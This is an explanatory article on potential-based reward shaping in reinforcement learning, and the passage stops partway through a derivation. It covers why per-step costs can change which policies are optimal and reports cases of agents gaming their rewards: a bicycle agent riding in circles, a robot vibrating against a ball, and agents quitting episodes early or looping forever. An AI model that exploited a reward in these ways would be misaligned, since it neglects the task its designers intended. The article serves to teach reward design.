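# Why per-step and per-action costs usually fall outside potential-based reward shaping

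## Reward shaping, potentials and the guarantee they give

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Reward shaping adds extra reward during training, on top of the reward that defines the task, usually so that the agent learns faster. The risk is that the agent learns to collect the extra reward and neglects the task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a family of extra rewards, each built from a "potential", that are guaranteed not to change which behaviour is best in any environment. Designers often add something that looks quite different, such as a fixed penalty for every step or every question asked, and the guarantee may not cover it.

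### Tasks, policies and returns

The standard model of a reinforcement-learning task is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state after a given action in a given state, a reward R(s, a, s′) for going from state s to state s′ by action a, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Here R is the task reward, which defines what the agent is supposed to achieve before any shaping is added.

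A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now. An optimal policy has the highest expected return any policy can achieve. A task is episodic if its runs end in a terminal state and continuing if they never end. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, so an endless run can accumulate infinite reward. Theorists usually add a condition that rules this out, such as requiring that every policy eventually reach a state where rewards stop.

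Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, uses a tiny example that will serve here too. A bicycle stands at the left end of a road with four places on it, s₁ to s₄, and a goal just beyond s₄. It can move left or right. Every move between two places has a reward of −1, the move from s₄ into the goal has a reward of 100, and there the run ends. There is no discounting. Riding straight to the goal gives −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. Every detour, one place back and then forward again, takes 2 off that. So the best policy is to go right everywhere. (A bicycle that paces to and fro for ever never reaches the goal at all, but its return sinks without limit, so it's no competitor.)

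### The bicycle that rode in circles

Rewards are added to R because an agent that starts out acting at random may take a very long time to reach the 100 even once, and until then it has only a string of −1s to learn from. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles in the field. The remedy and its name, shaping, come from psychology. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) use the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them.

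A dog trainer can keep adjusting the rewards as the animal improves, but a program's reward function usually stays fixed, and an agent can exploit it. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. Klassen quotes their report that the agent "drove in circles with a radius of 20 ...". It earned rewards on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

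The same failure occurs on the four-place road if every move to the right between two places earns an extra 3. Riding straight to the goal then gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But a step back and a step forward together give −1 + 2 = 1, so the bicycle can keep gaining reward by repeating this detour any number of times before it finishes, or by never finishing. Parr describes a similar case, in which a soccer robot with a bonus for getting the ball "vibrates" against it, touching it over and over, and never tries to score.

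One could try to fix such problems by making the bonus smaller. Parr calls this possible but tricky, and it has to be redone for each task. Ng and colleagues looked for a form of bonus whose size doesn't matter.

### Potentials and the telescoping sum

Their answer is to attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and to pay the agent for changes in it. The shaping reward, the extra that the designer adds to R, is then

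F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A move to a state of higher potential earns a bonus, and a move back incurs a penalty. On the road, Klassen sets the potentials of s₁ to s₄ at 0, 3, 6 and 9, and that of the goal at 9. A step right still adds an extra 3 to the reward, but a step left now subtracts an extra 3, so a detour changes the return by 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before shaping. Shaping raises the return of the straight ride from 97 to 106, and that of a ride with one detour from 95 to 104. Both returns rise by 9, so shaping doesn't change which ride is better.

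The same happens on any run. Let the run pass through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, so that it has T steps, and add up the shaping rewards with their discounts (each sum is over t, in the range shown):

```
Σ[t=0..T−1] γ^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

  = Σ[t=0..T−1] γ^t ( γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) )

  = Σ[t=0..T−1] γ^(t+1) Φ(s_{t+1})  −  Σ[t=0..T−1] γ^t Φ(s_t)

  = Σ[t=1..T] γ^t Φ(s_t)  −  Σ[t=0..T−1] γ^t Φ(s_t)

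  = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)
```

The third line splits the sum in two. The fourth only renumbers the left-hand sum, so that it runs from 1 to T instead of from 0 to T − 1. The two sums then contain the same terms for t = 1 to T − 1, with opposite signs. These terms cancel, which is called telescoping, leaving only the last and first potentials.

Suppose a run goes through three states A, B and C, with potentials 2, 5 and 10 and γ = 0.9. The step from A to B has a shaping reward of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. The step from B to C has a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4, which is discounted to 3.6 because it comes one step later. The total is 6.1, which matches the formula's 0.9² × 10 − 2. If the potential of B were 50 instead of 5, the first reward would be 43 and the second would be −41, or −36.9 after discounting. The total would still be 6.1, because the potential of B cancels out in any run that passes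 through B without starting or ending there.

The γ in the formula is essential, though Parr remarks that people sometimes leave it out in practice. Without it, F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If returns are still discounted as before, the total for A, B, C is 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 when B has potential 5, and 48 − 0.9 × 40 = 12 when it has potential 50. B's potential no longer cancels, so an agent could gain by going through B.

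People often explain potential-based shaping through cycles. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes that no cycle through a sequence of states gives a net benefit from the shaping. This is exactly true when γ = 1, because a cycle starts and ends at the same potential and its shaping total is zero. With discounting, the total can be positive. At γ = 0.9, a two-step cycle from a state with potential −10 has a shaping total of 0.81 × (−10) + 10 = 1.9. An agent still can't exploit this, because the shaping over an endless run from that state totals +10 whether the agent cycles forever or leaves and never returns.

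### The theorem of 1999

The result of Ng and colleagues has two halves, which quantify over different things. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on feature selection, restates both in an appendix. Both halves start from a fixed set of states, set of actions, discount factor and shaping reward F.

If F has the potential-based form, every policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R. Klassen adds the converse. The potential-based form is therefore sufficient for policy invariance, which means that the optimal policies are the same with and without shaping. This holds for all transition probabilities and task rewards.

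*Necessity.* If no potential Φ produces F, then there exist transition probabilities and a task reward R for which no optimal policy for R + F is also optimal for R.

The telescoping sum already makes sufficiency plausible, since it shows the return changing by an amount with no room in it for the agent's choices (the end of the run aside). Klassen goes through a proof that works state by state. Write Q*(s, a) for the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, by which Q*(s, a) equals the expected value of R(s, a, s′) plus γ times the best Q* available in s′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

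Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ replacing Q*. So the shaped value of every action in a state s is the old value minus Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for all actions in s, subtracting it doesn't change their order. The identity also holds for policies that aren't optimal, so a policy that falls slightly short of the best under R + F falls short by the same amount under R. This matters in practice because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

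Wiewiora gave another explanation of why potentials are harmless. Q-learning, a common algorithm, keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects it after each step. Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same corrections throughout learning as an agent without shaping whose table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, and the ideal guess is the optimal value of each state. Good guesses speed up learning a lot, and Ng and colleagues report substantial reductions in learning time from potentials based on distance and on subgoals. A bad guess can slow learning considerably, but enough experience corrects it.

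Necessity is easier to misread. Roughly, for γ = 1, if no potential fits F, then some two routes with the same start and end have different F-totals, say 3 apart. We can then build an environment in which the agent must choose between those routes, and a task reward that makes the route with the smaller F-total better by 2. Adding F makes the other route better by 1. We choose the environment and the task reward *after* F, specifically so that F changes which route is better.

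A shaping reward that isn't potential-based can still be harmless in a particular environment. In the road example, if each move right between two places earns a bonus of 0.5, no potential produces that bonus, because it sums to 0.5 around a cycle instead of 0. A detour still loses 1.5, since it earns an extra 0.5 and costs 2, so riding straight to the goal remains the unique best policy. But if each move between places costs 0.2 instead of 1, the same bonus gives the detour a net gain of −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, and the bicycle goes back to pacing.

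Ng and colleagues include this qualification in their abstract, which says that other transformations may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". A designer who knows the environment well can make such assumptions. Potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies without them, but a transformation that lacks this general guarantee is not necessarily wrong for a particular environment.

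### How the run ends

The telescoping sum leaves two terms. One contains the initial potential, Φ(s₀), which can't affect the choice of policy because it is fixed before the agent acts. The other, γ^T Φ(s_T), is the end term, and whether the agent can influence it depends on the kind of task.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the end term vanishes in an endless run if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because γ^T shrinks towards zero and Φ can't grow to offset it. With γ = 0.99 and potentials no larger than 100, the end term is below 0.005 after a thousand steps.

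Episodic tasks are different because a run stops after finitely many steps, in a state that depends on what the agent did. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a counterexample. From a state with potential 0, the agent can take one action to a terminal state g₁, with a task reward of 0, or another to a terminal state g₂, with a task reward of 100. It should go to g₂, but the designer has set Φ(g₁) = 1000 and Φ(g₂) = 10. With shaping, the reward is 1000γ for entering g₁ and 100 + 10γ for entering g₂. The wrong choice therefore has the higher reward for every γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the reward is 900 for g₁ and 109 for g₂.

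The theorem's guarantee that potential-based shaping is safe in every environment does not apply here, because the run stops too early. If the agent had to stay in g₁ forever, with no more task reward but with shaping still switched on, each further step would give a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1000 − 1000 = −100. The discounted total of these rewards would be −900, which would cancel the bonus for entering. Stopping the run at g₁ lets the agent keep the bonus and avoid the later penalties. The problem does not appear in the undiscounted version of the 1999 model, because all runs there end in the same state and therefore at the same potential.

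Grześ's remedy is to set Φ(s_T) = 0 for whatever state a run ends in. The last step then cancels the agent's earlier gains and losses from changes in potential, so the shaped return differs from the original only by −Φ(s₀). In the road example, giving the goal a potential of 0 changes the final reward from 100 to 91, and the straight ride has a return of 2 + 2 + 2 + 91 = 97, the same as under R alone.

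Two similar rules don't give the guarantee. In his doctoral thesis, Grześ had proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but the sum then stops one state earlier, at γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1)), which the agent can also influence. The 1999 paper, as he reads it, required that moves *out of* a goal state carry no shaping reward, which doesn't specify the goal's potential when the agent moves into it.

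Zero is the only shared potential for terminal states that guarantees the optimal policy is preserved both with and without discounting. Without discounting, any shared potential C works, as Grześ shows by a separate argument from linear programming. With discounting, a nonzero C fails whenever policies differ in how long their runs last. If C = 10 and γ = 0.9, the end term is 9 for a run that ends after one step and about 3.5 for one that ends after ten, so a positive C favours shorter runs and a negative C favours longer ones.

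Designers may also overlook some terminal states. Experimenters commonly cut runs off after a fixed number of steps, and in the telescoping sum the state where the cut falls is a terminal state like any other. If the bicycle run is cut off after three moves, no policy can reach the goal, so all policies have a return of −3 and are equally good. With Klassen's potentials left in place, the policy that gets to s₄ has a return of 6 and one that ends at s₂ has a return of 0, so shaping has created a preference where R had none. A state's potential needs to be set to zero only in runs that are cut off there, and it can keep its usual value in runs that pass through the state and carry on.

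Non-zero terminal potentials can help exploration. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) points out that when the only task reward is at the goal, zero terminal potentials give every run that misses the goal the same return, however close it came, so the agent loses a lasting hint about where to explore. The paper's method keeps non-zero terminal potentials and accepts that the shaped task may have different optimal policies. One learner trains on the shaped reward and decides how to explore, while a second learns from the same experience with the task reward alone and supplies the final policy. This is a sensible trade, but the guarantee now comes from the second learner instead of the potential.

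An added reward is therefore safe in every environment only if it meets two conditions. First, its terms must cancel along the run, which requires some Φ with F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on every transition. Φ may depend on time as well as state, an extension that *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) traces to Devlin and Kudenko. Second, the end term that remains must not depend on the policy. The simplest case to test is a step cost, which is the same penalty c at every step until the run ends.

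## A constant cost per step

Suppose a designer subtracts the same amount c at every step until the run ends, whatever the agent does. The shaping reward is then F = −c on every transition, and it has the potential-based form if some potential Φ satisfies

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = −c

on every transition that the task allows. That is one equation per transition and only one unknown per state. Most tasks have many more transitions than states, so a solution would be something of a coincidence. There are nevertheless two kinds of task that have one.

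### Loops and detours

Without discounting, the equation becomes Φ(s′) = Φ(s) − c, so the potential has to fall by c at every step. This is impossible around a loop, as it was for the bonus of 0.5 on the four-place road, because the step costs around a loop of n steps add up to −cn, while the potential differences add up to 0.

The same problem can arise in tasks without loops. In a network of one-way streets, for example, two routes might lead from A to B, one in 4 steps and one in 6. The step costs total −4c on the first route and −6c on the second, but the potential difference Φ(B) − Φ(A) is a single number and can't equal both.

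Discounting makes loops less of an obstacle. The discounted step costs around a loop of n steps from a state s add up to

−c(1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1)) = −c(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ),

and the telescoping sum for the same loop is γ^n Φ(s) − Φ(s), or −(1 − γ^n)Φ(s). The two agree if Φ(s) = c/(1 − γ). The length n has dropped out, so every state that lies on any loop must have this same potential. With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 it is 1.

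### Continuing tasks

In a continuing task with discounting, we can give every state the potential c/(1 − γ). The shaping reward on every transition is then γc/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ) = −c. A step cost in such a task is therefore potential-based shaping with a constant potential, and it can't change which policies are best. We can also show this without potentials, because runs never end and the step cost therefore lowers every policy's discounted return by the same amount, c/(1 − γ).

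The step cost doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it may still affect learning. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a step cost of 0.01 at γ = 0.99 has the same effect on Q-learning as raising every initial Q-value by 1. Untried actions then look better than those the agent has tried, so a small step cost can encourage exploration.

A large constant interferes more with learning. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reward Centering* on a queuing problem where an agent accepts or rejects jobs of four priorities, depending on how many servers are free. Accepting a job gives a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8, and rejecting it gives none. They added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, trained Q-learning on each version, and removed the added constant before comparing the results. The learning curves differed substantially, although all five versions rank policies alike. At γ = 0.99, a shift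 of 8 adds 800 to every true value. Q-learning has to learn that offset separately for every state and action while also trying to learn the much smaller differences that determine which action is better.

Their remedy, which they call reward centering, is to subtract a running estimate of the average reward. With it, the five curves were nearly the same.

### Episodes of known length

In an episodic task, the potential of a terminal state has to be 0, for the reasons that Grześ gave. This allows us to work backwards from the end. A state one step before the end must satisfy γ · 0 − Φ = −c, so its potential is c. A state two steps before the end has potential c + γc, and a state with n steps remaining has

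Φ = c(1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1)) = c(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ),

or simply cn without discounting.

This works only if the state determines n. Suppose an agent fills in a form with five fields, one per step, and can neither skip a field nor go back. When it has filled in two fields, three steps remain, whatever it writes in them. With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the potentials are about 0.0297 with three steps remaining and 0.0199 with two, and 0.99 × 0.0199 − 0.0297 is −0.01. The step cost is then harmless because every run from a given state incurs the same total cost.

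The road doesn't have this property. From s₄ the bicycle can enter the goal now or turn round and come back later. With the same c and γ, the move into the goal would require Φ(s₄) = 0.01, but s₄ also lies on a loop with s₃, which would require Φ(s₄) = 1. The form also loses its potential if it sometimes crashes and deletes a field, because the number of steps remaining is then uncertain.

For γ below 1, *Calculus on MDPs* gives a test that covers all these cases. A reward function comes from a bounded potential if and only if all endless runs from the same state have the same discounted total. In an episodic task, a terminal state counts as one that leads only back to itself. If the step cost stops there, a run that ends after T steps has a total of −c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). This total varies with T, so the cost passes the test only if all runs from the same state take the same number of steps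 to end. If the cost continued forever in the terminal state, every run would have the total −c/(1 − γ), and the cost would pass in every task.

The harmful environment in the 1999 theorem may have very odd transitions, such as jumps between distant squares of a grid, which a designer may know the real task lacks. *Calculus on MDPs* also proves that a shaping reward that fails the test can still change the optimal policies when the possible transitions are known, provided that the agent could have a way of choosing between any two next states. To make sure a step cost is safe, the designer therefore has to know something about the transition probabilities or the task reward, as well as the map of the grid.

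### A bonus for ending

Most episodic tasks have runs of variable length, and for these the sum itself is the best guide to what a step cost does. If a run ends after T steps, the discounted costs are

```
−c − γc − γ²c − … − γ^(T−1) c

  = −c (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

  = −c/(1 − γ)  +  γ^T · c/(1 − γ)
```

This is the telescoping sum for the constant potential c/(1 − γ), with the initial potential on the left and the end term on the right. So the step cost does telescope in a discounted episodic task, but the end term depends on the episode's length and can therefore change which policy is optimal.

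The first term is the same for every run. The end term favours shorter runs, as any positive potential shared by the terminal states does. It is exactly what the agent would receive if there were no step cost and it got a bonus of c/(1 − γ) on arrival at the end. Since the reward for the last transition is discounted by γ^(T−1), the bonus on that transition is γc/(1 − γ). A run that never ends gets no bonus. The equivalence also holds in expectation, so a step cost ranks all policies, including random ones, exactly as this bonus would.

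With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the per-step cost has the same effect on the ranking of policies as a bonus of 0.99 for ending the run in any way, including failure. If the reward for success is 1, this bonus is almost as large, even though the designer may think of the cost as a small adjustment.

The bonus affects the agent's choices less than its size suggests, because the agent will usually get it eventually and loses only through delay. Ending after 10 steps instead of 50 is worth about 0.30. But the step cost can still make giving up better than completing a long task. Suppose the agent can end the run in one step with nothing, or work towards a certain success with a reward of 1. Success is better however long it takes if there is no step cost, but only if it takes 70 steps or fewer when there is one. At 100 steps, the return from success is 0.37 − 0.63 = −0.26, compared with −0.01 for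 giving up immediately.

Without discounting, c/(1 − γ) is infinite, so the split into two terms no longer makes sense. The total is −cT, and ending one step earlier raises it by c.

A constant in the other direction has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent in a gridworld loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to take the shortest route. Naik and colleagues point out that centering these rewards would turn them all into zeros and make every policy equally good, which is why they don't recommend their method for episodic tasks. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a very similar grid to show that if the reward per step rises to +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal. The three versions differ only by a constant added to the reward at each step.

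### When quitting is the best policy

A constant cost per step does the clearest damage when success takes several steps and isn't certain. For example, an agent might either attempt a task that takes 8 steps and succeeds 30% of the time, or quit after one step. Success earns a reward of 1, and there is no discounting.

Without a step cost, an attempt is worth 0.3 and quitting is worth 0. With a step cost of c = 0.05, an eight-step attempt is worth 0.3 − 8 × 0.05 = −0.10, and quitting, which takes one step, is worth −0.05. The best policy is now to quit every time, even if the designer added the step cost to encourage quicker attempts.

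The agent quits because an attempt takes 7 more steps than quitting, and those steps lower its return by 0.35, which is more than the 0.3 it can expect to gain. The attempt's negative return is not the reason. If the agent had no way to quit, it would make the attempt and accept −0.10, since nothing better would be available.

Quitting is still the better choice with discounting. At γ = 0.99, the equivalent bonus on the last transition is 4.95. An agent that quits receives it immediately, while one that makes an attempt receives it 7 steps later, when its discounted value is 4.61. The difference of 0.34 exceeds the expected discounted reward from success, which is 0.28.

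The agent can end the run early by reaching any nearby terminal state, even if it has no action labelled "quit". A robot can fall over, or a car can drive into the nearest wall, if the designer ends the run there and attaches no further penalty. A penalty for failure can outweigh the bonus for stopping early, but the designer has to take that bonus into account when setting the penalty.

### A final charge that cancels the bonus

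With discounting, a step cost no longer affects the ranking if the last transition costs c/(1 − γ) instead of c. The first T − 1 costs add up to −c(1 − γ^(T−1))/(1 − γ), the last one contributes −γ^(T−1) c/(1 − γ), and the total is −c/(1 − γ) for every T. The larger final cost equals the discounted sum of the step costs from that transition onward if the run never ended. In the quitting example at γ = 0.99, the last transition would cost 5 instead of 0.05. Both options would then cost 5 in total, and the attempt would be ahead by its 0.28.

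(With γ = 1 no fixed final charge can do this, because the costs before it still grow with the length of the run.)

Adding a constant to a potential leads to the same final charge. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) starts with a potential that contains useful advice, such as the distance to a goal, and adds b/(γ − 1) to it in every non-terminal state. This shifts every ordinary reward by b. Terminal states keep a potential of 0, so the reward for the last transition shifts by b/(1 − γ) instead. Setting b = −c gives a step cost of c and a final charge of c/(1 − γ). Müller and Kudenko note that earlier work by Sun and colleagues shifted all rewards by a constant without treating terminal states separately, and that such a shift can change the best policy in an episodic task.

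The constant b makes no difference to the ranking, but it affects the first few updates of Q-learning. All table entries start at some value Q₀, and the first try of an action raises its entry only if the reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. If every step has a reward of −1 and Q₀ is 0, nearly every first try lowers the entry, even for good moves, and the agent turns to another action. Müller and Kudenko choose b so that an entry rises after a move to higher potential and falls after a move to lower potential. In this example, b is 1.

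They first tried this on a gridworld with γ = 0.95, a potential based on the distance to the goal, and episodes of at most 250 steps. When only the goal had a reward, the agent reached the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps if b matched the initial table, and failed with every other value they tried. When every step had a reward of −1, the matching b again did best, but the five training runs varied a lot, with some finding the goal quickly and others getting stuck moving in and out of an ordinary square where an earlier episode had been cut off. This happened because the last transition includes a large term, worth +20 when b = 1, which the agent receives wherever an episode stops, including at the step limit.

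The deep-learning experiments, in which a neural network replaces the table, used two standard control problems with γ = 0.99 and ten training runs per setting. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. Agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and b = 1 gave the best policies. Leaving aside the potential based on speed, b = 1 converts the step cost into a bonus for ending, because the reward changes from −1 per step to 0 per step and 99 on the last step. The two versions rank all policies the same way, but the agents learned better from the bonus.

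In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole and earns 1 for every step that it stays up. Zero and negative values of b beat training without shaping, but performance stayed close to zero with every positive value tested. A shift of b = 1 would add 100 to the reward on the step at which the pole falls. In theory, this compensates fairly for the shifted rewards that the agent gives up when the episode ends. But early in training, the agent has received the 100 and has no good estimate of the later rewards, so it could plausibly learn to drop the pole.

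These results limit what we can expect from the final charge. It restores the ranking of policies exactly, but it also adds one large term to the reward at the end of every run. An agent with limited training may respond to that term long before it has learned what offsets it.

### Agents that end early and agents that never end

Some of the best evidence on unwanted constants comes from agents that train on learned rewards, because a learned reward can contain a constant that nobody chose.

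In adversarial imitation learning, the agent has no task reward. It has expert demonstrations, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from the expert and not from the agent. The agent's reward is a function of D that rises as the agent becomes harder to tell apart from the expert. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, noticed that the choice of function matters for reasons that have little to do with imitation. One common choice, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so every step adds reward and ending the run gives up the reward from later steps. Another, log D, is never positive, so every step adds a penalty and ending the run avoids later penalties.

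A third function, log D − log(1 − D), comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) and can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so D is small and the rewards are mostly negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly end the episode early to avoid further penalties instead of imitating the expert. This is the quitting example in a trained system, except that the cost varies from step to step and fades as the agent improves. But an agent that has learned to end its episodes immediately gathers little experience to improve from.

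Their measurements of the opposite bias are more striking. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose task gives a bonus for every step it stays upright. They froze an untrained discriminator so that it output D = 0.5 for every input. The reward −log(1 − D) was then the same positive constant at every step, about 0.69 in natural logarithms, and contained no information about the expert. Agents trained on this constant reached episode rewards of around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and did better than agents trained to copy the demonstrations directly. Because a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, a constant positive reward per step acts as a penalty for falling, which is most of the guidance an untrained agent needs.

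The same function, −log(1 − D), failed in two simulated robot-arm tasks where speed mattered. The agent had to reach a block in as few frames as possible or push one block next to another. With 600 human demonstrations, it didn't recover the expert's behaviour at all. A three-state example in the paper shows why. The expert goes from s₁ to s₂ and then to the goal. A rival policy goes from s₁ to s₂, back to s₁, to s₂ again, and then to the goal. The backward step earns almost nothing because the expert never makes it, but the rival collects the reward for moving from s₁ to s₂ twice. With the paper's values of 0.3 for that move and 0.477 for entering the goal, and γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77 and the loop has 1.06, so the agent is rewarded for going in circles, as in the bicycle example.

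*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* fixes this by continuing the run after its end in an absorbing state, one that leads only to itself, and letting the discriminator learn a reward r_a for being there. The last transition is then worth its own reward plus γr_a/(1 − γ). If ordinary steps and the absorbing state both have a reward of −c, this equals −c/(1 − γ), the final charge derived above. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. The team also tried inserting the formula for the last transition directly, but this was much less stable than letting the agent learn the value of the absorbing state step by step. That fits the trouble Müller and Kudenko had with large final rewards. The method takes some extra work, as *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes, because each environment needs a wrapper that adds the absorbing states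 and makes a finite task endless.

Rewards can also be learned from people's preferences. People compare pairs of short segments of behaviour, and an algorithm looks for rewards that explain their choices, usually assuming that they tend to prefer the segment with the larger total reward. Knox and colleagues show that such data leave undetermined a constant added to every reward. If both segments have three steps, adding 5 to every reward raises both totals by 15, and the difference between them stays the same. But in a task with runs of variable length, the constant determines whether the agent should hurry to the end or stay away from it.

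People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave the preferences used to test this. In the task, a delivery agent moves about a grid, losing 1 or 2 per move depending on the road surface, gaining 50 at its destination and losing 50 if it runs into a sheep. The full dataset had 1,812 preferences. Some compared segments that ended at different times, padded to three steps with steps in an absorbing state whose reward was fixed at 0. These pairs determine the constant, because shifting the other rewards affects the two segments differently.

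Without those pairs, the standard method scored −12.7 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. A method based on regret, which is how far a segment's decisions fall short of the best ones, scored 0.999 on the same data. This method is not sensitive to the missing pairs because a constant that changes which decisions are best also changes the regret.

A score of −12.7 most likely means that the agent never ended its runs. Hitting a sheep gives a single reward of −50, whereas wandering forever at −1 per step gives a return of about −1,000 with the researchers' discount factor of 0.999. So the learned constant was probably too high, an error with the opposite sign from a step cost. The experiment is still good evidence for the mechanism, because removing only the pairs that determine the constant ruined the result.

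Many researchers avoid the problem by giving all runs the same length, which is the second exception above. Knox and colleagues suspect that the undetermined constant is part of the reason for this practice, though they found no one who had justified it that way. Others normalise the learned rewards or limit their size, which picks a constant without justifying it.

A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), predicts whether an agent will end a run by finding the loop in the task with the highest total learned reward. Without discounting, if that total is positive, the agent will not end the run, because it can accumulate unlimited reward by repeating the loop. If the total is negative, looping keeps lowering its total reward, so it will end the run. Whether this helps or hurts depends on whether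 the truly best policy ends the run.

They did 1,080 training runs on 90 small gridworlds, varying the number of preferences, the length of the segments and the amount of noise. In each run, they compared an agent that maximised the learned function over the long term, as if it were a reward, with one that took the action with the highest learned value in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop predicted which would do better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal. The bias towards or away from ending the episode therefore explains nearly all the differences, but it usually didn't affect performance in these small grids.

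The same criterion applies to a designer's step cost c, which lowers the total reward of every n-step loop by cn. Once c is large enough that every loop has a negative total, every optimal policy in such an undiscounted task will end its runs, even if the designer wanted them to continue.

Fixing the reward at 0 after an episode ends helps with learned rewards, though in the follow-up it only moved them towards the right level. It also assumes that people place no value on the time after the end. In the earlier paper, Knox and colleagues caution that someone may value that time, for instance because the agent is then free for other work. If that person values each step of free time at 0.2 and the algorithm counts it as 0, the learned reward for every ordinary step will be 0.2 too low, which amounts to an unintended step cost of 0.2.

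## Putting time or history into the state

On the four-place road, a step cost has no potential because the bicycle can make two moves, incur the cost on each, and return to where it started, where the potential hasn't changed. Adding a clock to the state removes these loops. Being at s₂ after one move and being at s₂ after three moves are then different states, so the bicycle can never return to a state it has left.

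### A potential that falls with the clock

Let t be the number of steps taken so far, and suppose there is no discounting. Give every state the potential Φ(s, t) = −ct. The shaping reward for any step is then

Φ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) = −c(t + 1) + ct = −c,

which is the step cost. The same potential handles the network of one-way streets, where routes of 4 and 6 steps from A to B required two different potentials at B. With a clock, B at step 4 and B at step 6 are separate states, with potentials of −4c and −6c.

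So once the clock is in the state, every undiscounted step cost has the potential-based form, and its sum telescopes:

Φ(s_T, T) − Φ(s₀, 0) = −cT.

But the terms cancel along the run and leave an end term of −cT, which is the total step cost again and depends on how long the policy takes. In the quitting example, with c = 0.05, the end term is −0.05 for quitting and −0.40 for the eight-step attempt. Quitting is still the best policy, because rewriting the cost as a difference of potentials hasn't changed any reward.

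### Paying the cost back

Grześ's rule removes the end term by setting the potential of a run's final state to 0. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that this already makes the potential depend on time, since the same state can have one potential in the middle of a run and another at the end.

With the clock potential, every step before the last still has a shaping reward of −c. The last step takes the potential from −c(T − 1) to 0, so its shaping reward is +c(T − 1), which cancels all the earlier penalties. In the quitting example, the attempt loses 0.05 on each of its first seven steps and gains 0.35 on the eighth. Quitting ends the run on its first step, so its shaping reward is 0. The attempt is worth 0.3 again and quitting is worth 0, as if the designer had never added a step cost.

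(Unlike a fixed final charge, the refund works without discounting, because it grows by c with every tick of the clock.)

The designer therefore has to choose between invariance and an effective charge. If the charges and refunds add up to the same total on every run, the agent gains nothing overall by saving steps. If two policies have different expected totals, the agent has a reason to prefer the one with the lower total, but the charge will reverse their order under any task reward that favors the other policy by less than the difference. A partial refund doesn't avoid this choice. Without discounting, refunding 80% of every charge of 0.05 leaves the same incentive as an ordinary charge of 0.01.

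### Time-varying potentials with discounting

For γ below 1, a potential that depends only on the clock has to satisfy γΦ(t + 1) − Φ(t) = −c. The constant c/(1 − γ) is one solution. If we subtract one solution from another, the −c cancels, and what remains must grow by a factor of 1/γ at each step. The general solution is therefore

Φ(t) = c/(1 − γ) + Kγ^(−t),

where K can be any number. The end term is

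γ^T Φ(T) = γ^T · c/(1 − γ) + K.

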